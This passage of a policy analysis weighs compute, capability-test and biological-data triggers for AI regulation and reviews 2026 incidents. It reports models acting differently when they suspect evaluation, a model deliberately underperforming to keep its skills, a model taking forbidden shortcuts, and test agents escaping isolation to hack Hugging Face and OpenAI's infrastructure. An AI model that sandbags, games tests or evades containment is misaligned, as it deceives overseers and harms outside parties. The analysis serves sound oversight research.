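Epoch's researchers concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would need either more staff or a threshold that changes with the technology. A changing threshold could, for example, cover only models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. In the median forecast, 11 new models would meet that condition in 2030, while almost 80 new models a year would cross a fixed line at 10^26 between 2028 and 2030.

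A legislature concerned with danger has a reason to lower the threshold over time instead of raising it. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was worth testing in 2025, a model with the same abilities is still worth testing in 2027, when it takes less computing to train. The table compares the two approaches. Its figures are based on the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's total, and on the range of estimates for how much better algorithms reduce the computing needed.

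| Early in | Fixed threshold | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 to 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 0.36 to 3.1 × 10^25 |

By early 2027 the threshold in the third column could be more than 30 times the figure in the last column, and possibly 270 times. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be below the threshold that rises with the largest training run. Such a threshold also makes one company's duties depend on another's spending. If xAI trained an enormous model, the law could immediately stop covering its competitors' models, even though they were no safer than before.

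A rising threshold is reasonable for detecting abilities that no model has had before, but it is a poor way to control abilities already known to be dangerous, because these take less computing to reproduce every year. Lowering the threshold keeps those abilities covered, but it would bring in a rapidly growing number of models, many of them harmless.

### Compute as a first filter

Imprecision matters less if compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, because test results would then decide what a developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written shortly after the veto of SB 1047, made the fullest case for such a filter. It argued that dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators could test those models and raise the threshold if they found no such abilities. Without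 a filter, it argued, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests, nearly all of them on models that could not be dangerous.

The argument about cost still holds. If each test cost $50,000, as in the earlier example, testing every model in the forecast for the EU's threshold would cost a total of $5 million to $15 million by the end of 2028. In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted these recommendations without a filter, a start-up that had trained a spelling checker would also have to pay for tests.

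The assumption about where new abilities appear has held up less well. The essay relied on the fact that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. By McCandlish's account, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. If regulators had tested the first models above that level, found nothing alarming and raised the threshold, they would have moved it further from the models below it that were advancing the frontier. Nesov, by contrast, guesses that Fable may have needed about 3 × 10^26, and that a model of its standard would still take about 10^26 even with the better methods of 2026. If so, California's threshold covers the most capable models for now, but with almost no margin.

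A filter that only decides which models to test should have a low threshold, because making a developer pay to test a harmless model is less serious than missing a dangerous one that nobody may look at again. That favours 10^25 over 10^26 for testing, even for people who agree with Sacks that 10^25 is too low for heavy duties. McCandlish himself argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. The essay had already partly addressed this by suggesting that the law also cover models of similar ability, as SB 1047's May version did.

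The events of 2025 and 2026 also make a company's research budget look like a better filter than the compute used for any one model. The algorithms that make small training runs productive come from many experiments. While OpenAI was using less compute for GPT-5's final training run, its yearly spending on computing for research and development was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would have covered OpenAI regardless of how its training totals moved. It would miss a small company that distilled a leading model, but a 10^25 threshold could miss that company too.

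Neither filter would select the virus-sequence model for testing. Epoch's researchers looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. A general threshold would have to fall to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the virus-sequence model, and by mid-2025 at least 324 models were above 10^23. A separate threshold for biological data could cover the laboratory without also covering hundreds of ordinary chatbots and image generators.

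## Experiments on capability tests and on biological training data

Legislators could base AI safety obligations on tests of what a model can do, or on whether it was trained on dangerous biological data, instead of on compute. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas.

### Turning a test into a legal threshold

Suppose a law covered any model that gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon. To apply the law, someone would have to decide what task the model must help with, how hard testers should try to make it succeed, what score would bring it under the law, who runs the test and when.

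Testing effort alone can determine whether a law covers a model. If a model completes a task on 20% of its attempts, testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure. If they allow ten and keep the best, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With a pass mark of 50%, the law would cover the model only under the second method.

The 2023 executive order partly addressed this problem. Its main definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, regardless of any safeguards the developer had added. Testers would have had to look for the worst a model could do, but the order did not specify a task or a score for the tests.

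AI companies have had to make the same decisions for their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse.

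| Decision | How Anthropic handles it |
|---|---|
| Task | Describes the harm a model could help with, and leaves the choice of test open |
| Effort | Tries to draw out a model's full ability; admitted in 2024 that some tests had lacked basic techniques for doing so |
| Pass mark | Sets no score for biology |
| Tester | Mostly the company itself, with some outside testing and review |
| Time | Before release |

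The policy compares a team using the new model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because each new model might otherwise look harmless compared with the one before it. But the company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Legal scholars would call these thresholds standards, and the company both interprets them and has to obey them.

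A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and according to the version history, the May version revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is changing this quickly, but a legislature could not amend a statute that often, and an agency that changed its test every few weeks would leave developers unsure of their obligations.

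Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for models that automate AI research, became hard to apply. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Legislators could copy this approach for fairly light duties, since comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than deciding whether it could replace a research team.

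### Novices in a real laboratory

The choice of task matters a great deal in biology, because a model can do very well on written questions and still be of little help in a laboratory. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 models and found that they now far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology.

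Written tests also show that AI helps beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of answers right on a set of biology questions and coding tasks, while novices with AI got more than 17% right. The exception was a long-answer virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of lab work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus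 from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

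So few people finished that the trial could say little about the main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

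Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Doubling the odds from a base rate of 6.6% gives a success rate of about 12.3%, so n is roughly 440. The trial would have needed nearly six times as many people as it had.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating this as a worst case. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, so it is more useful as a guide to testing them than as a measure of how dangerous they are now.

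The test is also very slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours across the whole group. At $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $570,000, four times the computing cost of the imagined virus-sequence model. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. If legal obligations depended on such a trial, the developer would usually have replaced the model before the results were available.

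### Who has to prove what

Suppose a law covered models that at least double a novice's chance of success. In the laboratory trial, the ratio of the two groups' success rates on the core tasks was 0.79, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the trial neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out, the law would have covered the models of mid-2025 if developers had to show that their models fell below the threshold, but not if the government had to show that the models reached it.

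The burden of proof can matter more than the pass mark. A developer benefits from small, noisy tests that rarely find anything if the government has to prove danger, but has a reason to pay for a better test if the developer has to prove safety. This favours a rebuttable presumption like the one in the EU AI Act, although a small laboratory might be unable to afford the evidence it would need.

### Models that suspect a test

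A capability trigger also relies on a model doing its best when tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people keep track of what AI systems are doing had weakened. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some had weakened faster than the institute expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report from ifeng, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

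*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Its success rate shifted substantially when it was told the correct purpose, and moved in the opposite direction when it was told a false one.

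That is awkward for a legal test, because legislatures normally publish what a law measures. Models learn from public text, so later ones could recognise the official test and predict the consequences of a high score.

Other evidence suggests that some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick and tentative experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that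 the company hardly estimated how much this altered the results, or in which direction.

These studies mostly concern how a model chooses to behave. A test for a legal trigger would measure what a model can do, and the model might fail such a test on purpose. In 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet discover that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

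A model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one, so a high score is much better evidence than a low one, provided that the model hasn't seen the answers. A law could therefore cover a model whenever it gets a high score, but not exempt its developer from further checks because of a single low score. Regulators could also publish the ability being tested and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as examination boards do. That would protect the test better than publishing everything, though developers would have less chance to find out in advance whether the law would cover their models.

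### Anthropic's judgement in November 2026

Anthropic had decided by September 2026 that its best model was past the lower biological threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

Part of the evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), came from an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to work on a problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated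 how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The exercise took much less of people's time than the laboratory trial, at 512 hours (32 participants working 16 hours each), not counting the graders' time. But its results are hard to relate to the threshold. Saving three weeks of work is a measure of speed, while the threshold depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. A model could search the literature extremely quickly and still lack that specialist's judgement. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

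Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. A regulator would need to know this before using such an exercise as a trigger, because a developer could otherwise dismiss each small increase in scores as insignificant.

He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its analysis of misaligned models, because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. An early version of the company's policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a larger model crossed a threshold, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods couldn't predict that margin with confidence. If the feasibility score jumped from 3 to 8 between one model and the next, testing every new model might reveal the jump, but only after the dangerous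 model existed.

### Outside testers and the timing of tests

Outside testing would make a developer's results easier to trust, but it is mostly voluntary. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed it. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. A law that applied only to models that had failed an outside test would have missed Mythos 5.1.

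*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors have to trust what a company tells them. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a law that relied on them could not take effect soon. The paper also warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust their systems, and recommends that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A legal status that expired this way would track the danger more closely, but a company could move in and out of the law's scope several times a year.

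Testing just before release may also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer could test partly trained versions, but weak results from one of them are poor evidence of how capable the finished model will be a few months later.

### The executive order's line for biological data

A developer knows what data it plans to use before training begins. The 2023 order relied on this when it set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, instead of 10^26, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

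The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a permanent reporting rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Regulators therefore never found out whether small laboratories would notice the rule or report honestly.

The order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered some real models. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual formula, its training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the threshold. But AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, used only a few percent of 10^23 FLOP, so a biological model can be very useful, and perhaps very dangerous, while staying below the threshold.

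### The meaning of "primarily"

Compute is fairly easy to count, but the order's other condition depended on the type of data. *Legal Considerations* notes that such characteristics are harder to measure than a dataset's size but can capture information that size misses.

Even a simple count of letters can give different results for nearly the same biological content. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each group of three specifies one building block of a protein, so the DNA for a protein has three times as many letters as the protein's own sequence. Suppose a developer combines a trillion tokens of ordinary text with 400 billion letters of protein sequence, counting each letter as one token. The dataset is 29% biological. If the developer stores the same proteins as DNA, they take up 1.2 trillion letters and the biological share rises to 55%. A rule that defined "primarily" as more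 than half would cover only the second dataset.

Mixed datasets create a larger gap. A general-purpose model could be trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of it on biological sequences. That tenth is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 50 times the order's biological threshold. Neither threshold would have covered the model, because its data were mostly ordinary text and its total compute was below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

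A better rule would count only the compute spent on biological sequences:

biological compute ≈ 6 × parameters × biological tokens

Diluting the data with unrelated text, such as cookery books, wouldn't reduce this number. The drawback is that very large models would cross 10^23 even if very little of their data were biological. In the example, 0.2% of the training would be enough. Most developers of those models already face other rules, so the extra cost would be modest, but they would have to search enormous datasets for stray biological sequences.

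Neither version distinguishes dangerous biological data from the rest, so a model trained on wheat genes counts the same as one trained on viruses that infect people. The rule could instead name those viruses directly, which would bring far fewer models under it. It could then also set a much lower compute threshold, or none.

### Biological tools and their safeguards

Surveys suggest that few developers of biological tools take precautions unless a rule requires them. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, cites a survey of 375 such tools that found only 3% had any safeguards.

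Most biological AI tools may not need safety obligations. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,100 of these tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They put 13 in the group that most needed action, and eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. A rule covering every biological tool would therefore include many harmless ones. Experts sorted the 57 by looking at what each tool does. Sorting them by type of training data would have been much less precise but taken far less work.

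Once a developer has published a tool openly, a regulator can't recall the copies. That makes it more important to identify a dangerous tool before release, and preferably before training.

### Leaving dangerous data out

The type of data used to train a model is a useful warning sign only if it affects what the model can do. Evo 2 provides some evidence that it does. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. When they tested the model on proteins from viruses that infect humans, its predictions of the effects of mutations were about as accurate as random guessing.

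In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents relevant to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and did about as well as the others on general tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

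Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Performance on harmless tasks did not fall significantly.

Other researchers have found that the effects of excluding biological data from training can be partly undone afterwards. Exclusion still makes misuse harder, especially for people without skill or resources, but a law shouldn't treat a filtered model as permanently safe. The data trigger should also apply to anyone who adds the missing data later.

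The order's clause did not consider whether developers had left dangerous data out. Evo 2 trained entirely on biological sequences and would have been at 22 times the threshold, even though its training data excluded dangerous sequences. The clause would not have covered a general model that trained on human virus sequences along with a larger amount of text. If the trigger instead named sequences from viruses that infect people, a developer could avoid the law by removing them, which would also make its model less dangerous.

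The vaccine laboratory can't work without those sequences, so it needs a way to use them under supervision.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in early 2026, would sort biological data into levels of control, similar to the physical safety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open. The tightest controls would apply to a narrow class of data that could teach a model how changes to a pathogen make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Approved researchers could still use this data in secure conditions.

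GISAID, a database of virus sequences that became central during the COVID-19 pandemic, already requires researchers to identify themselves and accept its terms before they get access. GenBank, run by the US government, lets anyone download sequences anonymously. New restrictions would do little to limit access to those sequences, because copies are all over the world, but they could do much more to limit access to measurements that nobody has published yet.

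Tiers would also solve part of the data trigger's verification problem. The organisation that supplied restricted data would have a record of each laboratory that had applied for it. A regulator could compare those records with the models that laboratories reported, much as French researchers compared companies' declared headcounts with their payrolls. There would be no such records for models trained only on open data.

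The burden would fall on legitimate scientists. If approval took three months, a vaccine team responding to an outbreak might miss the period when its work mattered most. A tiered system would need a fast route for emergencies and someone to decide who qualified for it.

### What a developer can know, and when

The virus-sequence laboratory chooses its data before it rents any chips, and training then takes about eleven weeks. If the law depended on a laboratory trial as long as the one in Massachusetts, results would take another eight weeks. A regulator could therefore get a warning at least 19 weeks earlier from a data trigger than from such a test. The trigger could also lead the laboratory to change its plans while doing so would still cost little.

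Training data provide an earlier but less informative signal than capability tests, because they only suggest what a model might be able to do. The laboratory might train its model badly and produce something useless, or the model might learn more from a small dataset than anyone expected. The data trigger works best as a reason to test a small model that nobody would otherwise examine, with the test results determining which precautions the laboratory must take.

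A rule based on biological sequence data would not cover the models in the novice trial, which were general chatbots trained on broad collections of text. Anthropic judges that its current models can meaningfully help people with basic training to make known weapons, yet none of them is likely to have learned primarily from biological sequences. The rule would cover only specialised models that can help an expert design a virus, which pose a different danger from chatbots that can coach a novice.

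## What the triggers did in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, officials and companies had to decide how rules like these applied to real events. Three cases are documented well enough to compare: a break-in by OpenAI's agents, a federal order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic's decision to restrict a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

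In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation and had reduced the models' safeguards to see how well they could hack. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

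Most triggers could not have applied. The agents had no customers, so triggers based on the number or type of users were irrelevant. Hacking during a test isn't on any list of regulated uses, such as hiring or lending, and no data trigger covers a model because it learned to write code. That left California's SB 53, which applies based on training compute and revenue.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could mean either of two things. A company has to report an event only if it involves a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also counts as a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

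- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

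The break-in is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The exception for tests might not have protected OpenAI, because its evaluation tested hacking rather than whether a model will deceive its developer. But for the clause to apply, a regulator would have had to find that the agents used deception as well as technical skill, and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to report.

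The definition of an incident is therefore enough to explain the state's answer, and Governor Newsom's response also points to it. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, asked officials to consider adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". Its list of possible amendments did not mention the compute threshold, and the quoted wording implies that the companies involved were already large enough for SB 53's heavier duties.

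None of this proves that the model had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed the compute threshold for leaving the break-in unregulated, and he may be right that the model was below it. But a lower threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable, because the law would still have required an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous kind of deception.

SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. Officials could learn about weak controls from these summaries, but they would still need a prompt report when controls fail.

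### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if an event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, even if nobody was hurt. Those ways included a covered model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls.

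The break-in fits that description well. The agents attacked a target that nobody had given them, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. OpenAI could have argued that the risk of a catastrophe had not increased, but a successful attack on an outside company would have been strong evidence against that argument. Wiener's case is therefore good if the model was large enough. If it was not, the final version of SB 1047 would have missed the break-in, as SB 53 did.

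| Rule | Would the model count? | Would the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only above 10^26 FLOP | Probably not |
| SB 1047, final version | Only above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Probably |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Also if a smaller model performed as well | Probably |
| EU AI Act | If it was in the strictest tier and the Act covers unreleased models | Possibly, since serious harm to property counts |
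| SB 53 with the change Newsom requested | Only above 10^26 FLOP | Yes |

CSIS found that every current US state bill on frontier AI defines catastrophe by a high death toll or very large monetary damage, while EU rules include harms such as disrupted infrastructure. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that the break-in exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and the laboratories' security.

The case for the narrower law, SB 53, is that SB 1047 would have demanded far more than incident reports, including the ability to shut a model down completely, which was one of the bill's most controversial provisions. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and does not dictate what a company's safety plan must contain. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 gathers evidence for later laws because legislators who act too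 early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed.

That is a sensible reason to keep a company's duties light, but not to keep incident reporting narrow, because incident reports are some of the most useful evidence a state can gather. SB 53 apparently required no report on the best-known AI accident of its first year. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom's September order revived the "kill switch" from the earlier bill, which he had vetoed two years before.

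A better argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could give officials too many reports to read, but a state office could read the number that OpenAI's incidents would have produced. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A definition that covered all of them would have produced 80 reports from one company. The office could also let companies send the minor ones in a monthly batch.

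California also had a remedy that did not depend on an AI trigger. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately. A court can decide whether a company was careless without knowing how much compute it used to train a model. However, a lawsuit comes after the damage, sometimes months later, so it gives no early warning.

### The export-control order of June 2026

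The federal government acted much more forcefully a month before the break-in. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models, and customers got them back on 1 July.

The order combined a customer trigger, nationality, with the names of two products. Officials presumably chose those products for their abilities, but no test score or compute threshold decided whether the order applied. Naming a product prevents companies from gaming a published threshold, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips. But an order that names specific models does not cover later ones, so officials have to keep issuing new orders. SB 53 and the EU AI Act can require documents and tests for a model like Mythos, but neither makes access depend on a customer's nationality.

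Anthropic would have found it hard to exclude only foreigners. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Most driving licences do not prove it either, and many Americans have no passport. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because the order applied to people rather than places. A block would have missed a French engineer working in Texas and shut out an American on holiday in Paris.

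Business customers make the check harder still. A bank that gives a model to 20,000 employees would have to establish each one's citizenship. A software company that builds the model into its product might not know its users' names. The proposed identity checks for cloud customers raised a similar difficulty, but a cloud company rents large amounts of computing to relatively few customers, while a chatbot may have millions of users.

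Checking nationality was therefore probably a large part of the obstacle at first, since no company could have checked all those people overnight. It explains the full 19 days less well, because banks already verify passports online and Anthropic could have started readmitting Americans who had passports. Doubt about which checks the government would accept, or hope that it would soon change its mind, may have mattered just as much.

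The withdrawal affected every user, including the Americans whom the order allowed to continue. Suppose the two models had a million users, 400,000 of them foreign, and that 50 users were planning an attack, 20 of them foreign. If access was worth $5 a day to each harmless user, the 19-day withdrawal would have cost those users about $95 million, or $1.9 million for each dangerous user stopped. Excluding only foreigners would have cost about $38 million and stopped 20 dangerous users, also $1.9 million each.

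The two figures match because foreigners in this example are no more likely to be dangerous than Americans. Nationality is a useful trigger only if it predicts danger. If 45 of the 50 dangerous users were foreign, excluding foreigners would cost about $840,000 for each dangerous user stopped. But a foreign intelligence service can keep its access by recruiting an American or buying an American shell company, while an ordinary student in Brazil will lose access. The withdrawal also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair software flaws, so it may have increased some risks while reducing others.

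### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Two months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. CSIS notes that Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

Anthropic limited access to the model because of its capability, and it chose who got access by type of customer. With only a capability trigger, it would have had to release the model to everyone or keep it from defenders as well as attackers. If it had considered only the type of customer, it would have had no reason to treat this model differently from less capable software.

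A list of approved customers is also much easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners. Anthropic had to identify only the organisations it chose, whereas the June order required it to establish whether each person who wanted access was foreign. But a short list leaves out many people who would use the model well. For example, a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies rely on might need it more than a large bank does.

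No AI law required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. Anthropic measured the danger and chose the customers itself, and a competitor with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone. SB 53 would at most have required Anthropic to publish documents about the model and its risks, and only if training had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Once the model was on the EU market, the EU AI Act could have placed it in its strictest tier because of its capabilities, regardless of training compute. Anthropic would then have had to reduce the model's risks, perhaps by limiting access.

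### The unpublished White House framework

The release led the Trump administration to consider reviewing models before companies released them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would go on sale only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June was milder, setting up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. According to CSIS, the federal government's AI testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

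The government has not published the framework. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether companies could really refuse. A week later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework exempted US companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

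If the report about open-weight models is correct, the exemption depends on how a company releases a model and where the company is based, not on how dangerous the model is. A developer with a worrying model could avoid review by letting everyone download it, and nobody could then recall the copies. Few companies would give away a leading product just to avoid a review, but the exemption would give an undecided company one more reason to make its model downloadable.

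The best argument for secrecy is that companies can't design a model to fall just below a threshold they don't know. The US tax authority likewise keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which tax returns to audit, but taxpayers can still look up how much tax they owe. Secrecy therefore makes much more sense for choosing whom to inspect than for deciding who has a duty.

Keeping the threshold secret may not even prevent gaming here, because the companies that would gain most from a favourable threshold probably know the most about it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working together on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Companies in those discussions can learn roughly where the threshold is and argue for moving it, an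 advantage that new laboratories outside the discussions lack. Journalists and rival companies also can't check whether an exemption was justified.

Secrecy also makes planning harder. The June order provides for government access up to 30 days before release. A start-up that expects its new model to be competitive for four months would lose about a quarter of that time by waiting 30 days for an unnecessary review. If it skips the review and officials object, it may have to withdraw the model from paying customers.

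A company could in theory avoid that problem by declining the voluntary review, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Anthropic's experience in June helps explain why. After seeing the government force a leading developer to withdraw its models, other companies will hesitate to refuse. The framework therefore has some of the force of law, but no published definition that a company could read or challenge in court.

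### California's November report

Newsom's September order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published in November after consulting four outside experts. The report recommends reporting more kinds of incident to the government and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A clear definition matters more with the shorter deadline, because a company that discovers strange behaviour on a Friday evening would have only until Sunday evening to decide whether the law covers it.

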